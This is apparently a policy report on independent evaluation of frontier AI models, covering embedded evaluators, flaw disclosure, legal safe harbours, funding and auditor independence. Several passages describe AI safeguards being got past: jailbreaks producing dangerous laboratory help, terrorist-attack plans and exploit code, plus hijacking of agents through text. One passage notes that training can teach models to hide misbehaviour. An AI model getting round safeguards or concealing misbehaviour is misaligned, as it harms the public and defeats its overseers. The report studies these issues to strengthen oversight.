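A developer may also worry that an evaluator's notes will end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing to admit evaluators, which gives those that most need outside scrutiny a reason to refuse it.

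Evaluators can promise to warn the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the worst findings. If an agreement includes an exit clause, the evaluators should at least be free to announce that the developer used it.

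### Getting too close to the host

People who share an office for months tend to become friends, and some AI evaluators already know the people they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR.

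Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, but that doesn't address friendships with its staff. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work outside the developer should periodically review the embedded team's findings. This would help, but less in a small field, where those colleagues may have the same friends.

METR's conduct so far counts against the harshest version of the criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR disagreed with its host in public and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. However, neither statement stopped a launch or cost Anthropic much money, so nobody yet knows what either side would do about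 a finding that did.

The point about withdrawal is harder to answer. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. That protects the reports METR completes, but it doesn't guarantee that METR will be there to write the next one. Bank examiners have more security, because a bank can't send them away when it is unhappy with them.

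### Scarce staff

Only a few organisations can do this work, and METR is already involved at both companies. If five developers each hosted six evaluators, they would need 30 people with rare skills. METR's autumn assessment took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 people × 11 weeks), compared with three person-weeks for the March pilot. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but more money might not help quickly because experienced evaluators take years to train.

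Evaluators embedded in a company are unavailable for other work, such as testing models before release. A national institute with 40 technical staff would lose 15% of them by sending six to one company. That might still be a good use of their time if the company's internal systems posed a greater risk than the models awaiting release. Occasional visits would probably be enough for a developer whose models are well behind the frontier.

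### Turning access into evidence

Brookings objects that access is not evidence, and asks how to make sure the results of this access are useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR had internal data that no outsider had seen when it estimated Anthropic's progress, but it still couldn't narrow the range of estimates much. One measure, based on the company's benchmark scores, showed models improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would mean very little had changed, while the high end would mean the company was making almost three years of progress in one year, compared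 with its earlier pace. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

Embedded evaluators can make their access more useful by writing down, before they start, which results would change their minds. This makes it harder to explain away an awkward finding later. They can also leave behind tests that another team could rerun after the company next changes its systems. A second team could also analyse the same confidential data without seeing the first team's answer. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason to believe a conclusion whose evidence they can't see.

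Redaction matters especially to governments that have no evaluators inside these companies. Most will see only the published version of a report, and their experts can't repeat an analysis when the developer has removed the data behind it. An agreement could let a few cleared officials read the full version, much as OpenAI's oversight committee will read the full version of Transluce's report.

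## Reporting findings and getting them acted on

Suppose a national institute tests a model two weeks before launch and finds a way of phrasing questions that gets past the safeguards and produces a correct explanation of why a dangerous laboratory procedure keeps failing. This discovery makes nobody safer until the developer fixes the weakness or postpones the launch. Others may also need to know, because the same phrasing might work on a rival's model.

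### Who needs to know what

| Recipient | What they need | What to hold back | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The prompts, the answers, the model version and settings, and how often the method works | Unused test questions and secret intelligence about attackers | The developer could train on the questions, and the intelligence could leak |
| The government | How serious the danger is, who could exploit it, and what the developer plans to do before launch | The working prompts, except from specialists who will check them | Most officials can decide without them, and every copy could leak |
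| Other evaluators | Enough of the method to try it on other models | The developer's trade secrets | A leak could end the developer's cooperation |
| The public | What the institute tested, the result and its margin of error, and whether the developer responded | The prompts and the dangerous answers | Attackers could use them |

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and the relevant executives, which makes it harder for a product team to bury. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

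Institutes in different countries need rules for what they tell each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network of institutes, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Our institute's method might belong in the last group, since a partner could use it to check a model from its own country but could also leak the method.

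### How much to publish

Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Its main reason is that people can't interpret a score on its own. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. Readers also need to know the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. With these details, other researchers can find mistakes and sometimes repeat the work.

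The institute makes exceptions for hazardous datasets, methods of defeating safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. Even then, it wants evaluators to describe how they made and checked a dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples. It also suggests publishing only some of the test questions. If a model does much better on those than on the unpublished ones, it was probably trained on them.

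The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* argues for more caution about biology. A report can create an information hazard by revealing something useful to an attacker, or an attention hazard by making people aware of a kind of misuse they hadn't considered. The Forum therefore proposes three tiers of reporting, with different information for different audiences.

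Both approaches would keep our institute's prompts secret. A harder case is the sentence "the model is most helpful in working out why a procedure failed". An attacker could learn from it what to use the model for, even though it contains no recipe. The institute could leave out which step the model helps with and still publish that the model gives dangerous help, how confident the institute is in that finding, and whether the developer has fixed the problem. Developers shouldn't have the final say on which details are too hazardous to publish, because the details that would help attackers are often the ones that would embarrass the developer.

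Evaluators can report a serious failure in terms the public understands without publishing the dangerous details. For example, in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for the US Congress, reported that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

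Contracts can keep harmless findings secret too. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warned that confidentiality agreements may limit what outside testers can tell the public. Governments can also be secretive. Marcus (2026) complains in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knows what the American framework for evaluating frontier models contains.

### Why AI flaws are harder to disclose than software flaws

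Software researchers have a well-tested procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to write a fix. The vendor releases the fix, the researcher publishes the finding, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue so everyone can check whether their systems have it.

AI complicates nearly every step, starting with what counts as a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) give the example of a spam filter in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. People expect a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is almost useless, while a report of a reliable way past the filter is valuable. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits, and propose an independent panel to settle disputes. This approach only works if developers state the purpose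 and limits clearly.

AI flaws are also often intermittent. In March, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of safety problems that aren't ordinary security bugs. To qualify, an attack that uses text to hijack a user's AI agent must work at least half the time. A threshold like this saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that work only 10% of the time, which an attacker can keep repeating until one succeeds.

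A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting a faulty line of code, but Cattell and colleagues note that the developer of an AI model may have to retrain it, change its design or narrow its purpose. OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), though the company sometimes runs private campaigns for particular dangers such as biological misuse. OpenAI considers paying for flaws outside the programme's listed categories if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition is convenient for the staff who handle reports, but the flaws that are hardest to fix may be the ones that most need reporting.

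Even when a developer fixes a flaw in a closed model, outsiders may be unable to confirm the fix. The old version is gone, so they can't reproduce the problem or compare the two versions.

Finally, one flaw can affect many models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. The person who finds a flaw therefore has to contact each company separately. One system's form has 7 fields and another's has 53, and only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports. Companies that build on a model may need a warning too. At the 2024 workshop summarised by Princeton CITP, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw that affects all of these companies.

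Longpre and colleagues built a free reporting tool that sends one report to as many developers, government agencies and databases as the reporter chooses. The form has only six required fields, with others for more detail where it's relevant. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system, with coordination centres where a company could subscribe to reports about its own models.

These tools would save reporters a lot of work, but a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not storing reports centrally, though each recipient still holds a copy. They haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. For a dangerous flaw like the one our institute found, it would be safer to tell the affected developers first and send the full method to others only if they need it.

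### What happened to Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 shows what can happen when nobody has agreed whom to tell first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and the government hadn't objected. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to the Miami Herald (2026), they reported this to the Commerce Department and not directly to Anthropic, although Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor.

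On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to a model, and the company withdrew it from everyone. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do the same thing. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders write the kind of code at issue to understand and repair flaws, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said any fix would make the model less useful to them.

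Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a filter that blocks some cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared framework for jailbreaks. The finding led to action very quickly, but the government acted before the experts had agreed how serious it was. If Amazon had sent Anthropic the evidence first, with a short deadline and a copy to a technical government body, Anthropic could have answered before the government decided. Going straight to the government would make more sense if attackers were already using the flaw or the developer had a record of ignoring reports.

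A government clearinghouse could sort such reports, and Axios expected that one being set up by the US government would handle jailbreaks. But a clearinghouse needs enough experts to judge the reports it receives. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises about its Gold Eagle programme were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first.

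### Legal protection for testers

The institute in our example has the developer's permission to test, but an academic who finds the same weakness in a public product may not have it. The terms of service may forbid attempts to get past the safeguards, so the academic could lose their account or face a lawsuit. A legal safe harbour is a promise, in a company policy or a law, that people who test in good faith and follow certain rules won't be penalised for it.

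Protection for outside researchers is patchy. Stanford HAI describes a study of seven leading developers that found none offered it comprehensively. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for its customers. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers, exempts them from some of its terms of service, and supports them if someone else brings a claim. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any developer that has adopted the safe harbour.

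American law offers researchers less protection. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on frontier AI and found that none had a safe harbour for security research that uses AI.

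A company's promise also can't make an illegal act legal. Someone who reports that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime just by keeping the evidence. Longpre and colleagues' tool therefore doesn't accept such reports and instead directs people to the appropriate authorities.

Brundage and colleagues note that a professional auditor earns little compared with the damages it might face, and may reasonably turn down the riskiest systems. But if the law protects auditors too broadly, it could leave a gap in liability. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a model's safeguards and the model then helps someone carry out an attack. If the auditor has immunity and the developer successfully argues that it reasonably relied on the auditor, the victims can't recover anything from either.

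Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour that avoids this gap and protects only people who follow established practice, report flaws responsibly and don't misuse what they learn. It would protect them from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by protecting testing and reporting while leaving the developer fully liable to anyone its product harms. There is much less reason to protect a careless or dishonest approval than an honest report of a flaw.

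### How often companies respond

The best evidence on whether companies act on findings is a November 2026 study from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 findings about frontier models in these reports and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

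Of the findings the study could assess, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. They defined such a response as a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They also found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

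The 86% figure may overstate how many serious findings companies ignored. A company might fix a weakness without announcing it, to avoid drawing attackers' attention or admitting a mistake, or announce a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% ((25 + 77)/179). Nobody outside the companies knows whether the true rate is closer to 14% or 90%. Some of the reports also came out only about three months before the study, which left little time to retrain a model.

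Other limitations could make the record look better than it is. A documented response may not have worked, and the study couldn't count findings that confidentiality agreements kept out of public reports. Still, the study shows fairly convincingly that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has dealt with a known danger. Even if the company has fixed everything, that is a problem for a hospital choosing a model or a minister deciding whether voluntary testing is enough.

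Companies do fix some problems privately, and Brundage and colleagues report such fixes after British and American pre-release testing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have also said that government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack methods in their models. Companies have good reasons to cooperate before launch, when a fix is cheaper and avoids bad publicity. These examples show that the process can work, but they don't show how often it does, because someone chose to make them public.

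### What unanswered findings cost

Suppose an institute spends $10 million a year and makes 20 serious findings, of which developers fix four. If it doubles its budget and its findings, it will get eight fixes for $20 million. If it instead spends an extra $1 million on following up, and this raises the share of findings that developers fix from 20% to 60%, it will get 12 fixes for $11 million. These figures are invented, but a country where developers fix few of the findings should probably try to raise that share before hiring many more evaluators.

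Critics have argued for some time that evaluation findings may not be acted on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that policy proposals failed to ensure that evaluation results led to meaningful action. Gabriel Alfour, in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, objects that evaluators and developers stay on friendly terms only until a result requires something developers won't like. The Torchbearer Community, which Alfour co-founded, sums up the argument by saying that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone must act on them.

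A warning that nobody has to act on can still help a government prepare for an attack or persuade a bank to choose another model. The Fable 5 order also shows that a government can restrict a model because of a single finding. But the order was an improvised use of export controls, and an institute can't plan on officials doing something similar again.

### Making a response more likely

The easiest remedy is a deadline for a written reply. The developer might have ten working days to say, with reasons, that it has fixed the problem, will fix it by a certain date, disputes the finding, or accepts the risk. A deadline for the fix is harder to set because retraining may take months. While it works on a fix, the developer could restrict access or switch off the affected feature. A company can meet a reply deadline with a letter of no substance, but the letter would at least record who knew about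 the danger and when.

Evaluators need a fair way to resolve disputed findings. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors in a draft and record its objections in the final report. If the company and the auditor still disagreed, an arbitrator would decide without holding up the whole audit. Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is a good reason to include such a step.

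Re-testing shows whether a fix works. If the developer trains the model to refuse the exact prompts in our institute's report, those prompts will stop working, but slightly different ones may still succeed. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) warns that safety penalties can select for concealed misbehaviour. The evaluator should use prompts that the developer hasn't seen, and enough of them to catch a weakness that appears only occasionally. This takes staff and computing time, so an institute needs to reserve both when it plans the original test. For minor flaws, the developer's own evidence is probably enough.

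If a developer hasn't dealt with a serious finding, the institute would escalate it first to the company's board. The board can overrule a product team, but it has the same commercial interest in a launch. It also has to be clear who can stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. A government is more independent and may have the power to restrict a model, but it needs technical staff to judge the finding and a quick way for the company to contest it.

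A country could start by setting reply deadlines for every serious finding and re-testing the worst, and escalate only when the launch is close or the developer refuses to act. The institute could also publish a log with the date of each serious finding, its general type, whether the developer replied, and whether a re-test confirmed the fix. It could delay an entry while publishing it would help attackers. Companies that fix problems quietly would get credit, and researchers would no longer have to guess how many missing responses were failures to act.

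## Who pays and appoints evaluators

An evaluator that reports a serious flaw may antagonize the company that hired it, gave it access to the model or might later employ its staff. A developer can influence an evaluator by paying it, choosing it, controlling its access, limiting what it publishes and hiring its staff, although people often treat independence as a question of money alone. Most current arrangements address only some of these problems.

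### The parts of independence

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick one it expects to be lenient, even if it doesn't pay that evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose which evaluators to give internal access. They picked respected organisations, but another developer could pick a more lenient one and announce the result in much the same words.

Evaluators have done the most to address who pays them. METR relies mainly on donations, has accepted no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an older fundraising post for METR, Barnes was still open to such gifts if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

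Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI developers. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and it refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. But it would lose a large share of its revenue if these employees stopped giving, and it is now assessing one of the two developers.

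METR shows that an evaluator can take no fee and still depend on a developer. Developers give it many free tokens and access to unreleased models. With enough donations, METR could buy its own tokens, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Most of METR's reports on particular models rely on developers' cooperation, so losing it would end much of this work. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public and has so far kept its access.

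Developers also keep some control over publication, regardless of who pays. Anthropic has the right to redact METR's reports, and OpenAI limits what Transluce may publish.

Staff move between evaluators and developers. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with developers for staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's autumn assessment of the company. METR disclosed this, which is better than silence, but disclosure doesn't remove the evaluator's reason to please a possible employer.

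### An experiment with factory inspectors

The best evidence that changing who appoints and pays auditors changes what they report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for false reports. Audits often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors were probably inventing their figures.

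Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a treatment with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
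2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

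Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the treatment group were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the effect held when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under each, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

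Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical plant from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a better report.

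### Few evaluators and few clients

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs more than most. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked for several hundred plants. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for a given danger, and only a few companies build such models. If three evaluators are qualified to test for biological risks, a developer assigned evaluators by lottery will still deal with each of them regularly. The evaluators will also know that most of their future work depends on the same few companies.

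Back-checks also work differently when there are few assessments. If five developers each have four assessments a year, a 20% sample would produce four back-checks. With five evaluators, that is less than one each, far too few to show that any of them is biased. But with only 20 assessments, a country could afford to have a second team repeat the most important tests in all of them.

It is also harder to tell when an AI evaluator is wrong than when a pollution auditor is. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. Two competent AI teams can honestly get different results because one was better at eliciting the model's capabilities. Linking pay to agreement with a back-check could therefore punish a team that found something new. It would be safer to use back-checks to find out whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and reported the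 results accurately.

The treatment also relied on the law. Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, and the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. An AI developer that admits evaluators voluntarily could refuse an evaluator assigned by lottery, or ignore the report.

The experiment's most useful lesson for AI is probably that certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off didn't produce honest reports while the client chose and paid the auditor and hardly anyone checked the work. AI evaluators, many of whom took the job because they worry about AI, may be less likely to falsify results outright. But they could still soften a conclusion or leave out a test the developer dislikes, and rechecking the numbers wouldn't necessarily reveal either.

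### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | What it has going for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Money is available whenever a model needs testing | The evaluator may fear losing the client |
| A pooled industry fund | No single developer can stop an evaluator's pay | Developers together can still shrink the fund or leave it |
| Government | The evaluator needs no commercial income | Ministers can cut the budget or favour a domestic company |
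| Philanthropy | The evaluator can choose subjects that no client would pay for | A few donors may supply most of the money, and some have investments in AI |
| Insurers | They lose money if they rely on a lenient evaluator | They care about losses they insure, which may exclude the worst ones |

Companies normally pay for their own commercial audits, and having AI developers do the same may be the only way to fund hundreds of routine assessments quickly. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial, so accreditors have to supervise the auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. This could happen if a developer defended itself in court with a certificate from an auditor it had chosen.

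Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work on frontier models, but most of an evaluator's money can come from one donor. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An evaluator that relies on one dominant donor instead of a client depends on that donor's priorities. METR has a longer list of supporters, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, so it could probably survive losing any one of them.

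In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that insurers could charge less to AI developers that pass credible outside assessments. They cite a German precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the testing organisations now known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie admit that AI is harder to insure. An insurer with 1,000 boilers, each with a 1% chance of exploding in a year, can expect about ten claims and set its prices accordingly. An insurer covering a handful of AI developers, with no record of catastrophes, would have to guess, and one disaster might cost more than it could pay. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that make clear who must pay for the harm.

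### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a pooled fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so contributions would have been about $9.5 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would pay for several audits at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, at $1 million or more each.

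The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, and choose and pay one for each job. An assessor could work with the same company only for a set period. Assessors could report attempts at interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

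This would solve the problem of who pays evaluators and most of the problem of who chooses them. But developers would still control access, and a company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing unless a law prevented it. It could also pay less by classifying some spending as something other than general-purpose AI. It would be hard, too, to make a fund run by the industry's own forum look independent, which is presumably why Koivula and Tlaie would hand it to a separate non-profit so early.

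### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) gives a similar job to a body under government oversight. Its September proposal has four steps:

1. Create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of the firms that audit AI.
2. Accredit auditors against minimum standards.
3. Fund the system through industry fees, so that new auditing firms can afford to enter the market.
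4. Have the clearinghouse assign auditors to audits, so that developers can't choose their own.

The proposal keeps the testing itself in private hands partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This is a reasonable argument against having an agency do everything. But a politicised government could also pressure the clearinghouse, for example by influencing which auditors it accredits. The clearinghouse would need protected funding and published rules for assigning work.

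As in the Gujarat treatment, an outside body would assign the auditors and the money would come from a common source. But the developers' fee is opt-in, so a careful developer might join to impress its customers while a careless one stayed out. Governments could change that by buying AI only from companies that take part, or by counting a clearinghouse audit towards a legal duty such as the one in Illinois.

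### Auditing the auditors

After the Enron scandal, the United States still let companies choose and pay their own auditors but began supervising those auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this.

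People in the audit trade are asking for similar rules in AI. Sullivan, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that rules protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), asks who audits the AI auditors. Both were responding to the White House Accord, an agreement with AI companies that OpenAI cites as a reason for its embedded assessments. They lead audit businesses, or are close to that role, and their firms, A-LIGN and Schellman, might gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, so they shouldn't settle the question of who supervises them. Sullivan's argument is still sound, because a buyer who can't judge quality will tend to choose on price, as Gujarat's factories did.

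An AI oversight board could read a sample of each auditor's working papers, interview the staff and have a few tests repeated, but it would have to do this regularly. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it thought their reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. The board would also need inspectors who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the developers or for the evaluators it would inspect. The European Union has started on the narrower question of who should qualify as an evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

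### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have written rules for themselves in the meantime. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, which SecureBio and others have adopted. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) followed in September, when developers were promising to let evaluators in. It sets five conditions:

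- Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
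- Developers don't retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's current pilot doesn't meet the last of these conditions. The conditions would have stopped Enron's auditor from selling it so much consulting. But they let a developer choose its evaluators and pay them a flat fee, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors. The signatories include outside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of organisations that hope to do this work.

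Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it can miss someone who left one of those companies last month or has a job offer from one. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also bars financial control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still held. A few more checklist questions would easily close most of these gaps.

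### The dispute over evaluators' ties

In September 2026, as the White House and the developers considered who should check AI, some officials and executives complained that the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR.

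Critics also object to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has heavily funded AI safety. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had similar links to a group called "Cleaner Futures". Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing institute AVERI, also came from a developer, having worked on policy at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

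METR points to its refusal of company money, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small field, and that people who have worked at a developer know best how to test its models. Under its conflict policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of its staff's conflicts would trust an assessment materially less.

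The critics' two complaints imply opposite biases. Someone with friends at a developer might play down its risks, while someone who joined effective altruism out of fear of AI might exaggerate them. These biases won't reliably cancel out, and a reader can't correct for them by adjusting every result in the same direction. Bak-Coleman documents many connections but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. The oil comparison is also imperfect, since some donors support evaluators because they think AI is dangerous.

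But Bak-Coleman's main point concerns public trust, and METR's own test supports it. Many reasonable people would trust an investigation of a company less if an investigator's spouse later joined the board of the company's foundation, even if the investigation was fair. A ban on company money doesn't help with this. It would help more if people from outside this circle, such as academics in other fields or staff of a foreign institute, checked the most contested findings.

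### What strict rules would cost

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave too few evaluators, though it would be the easiest way to avoid conflicts. Suppose a country has 100 people who can evaluate frontier models, and 40 of them left a developer within the past four years, eight from each of five companies. A rule that bars people from evaluating their former employer for four years after they leave would leave 92 available for each developer. If the rule also covered their former employer's competitors, only 60 would remain, and the 40 excluded might include many of the people best at eliciting models' capabilities.

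Company shares cause a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell theirs until some time after they leave, so a strict ban on shareholding would exclude them even if they were willing to sell. Transluce's narrower policy keeps people out of an evaluation if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in the developer, but lets them evaluate other companies' models.

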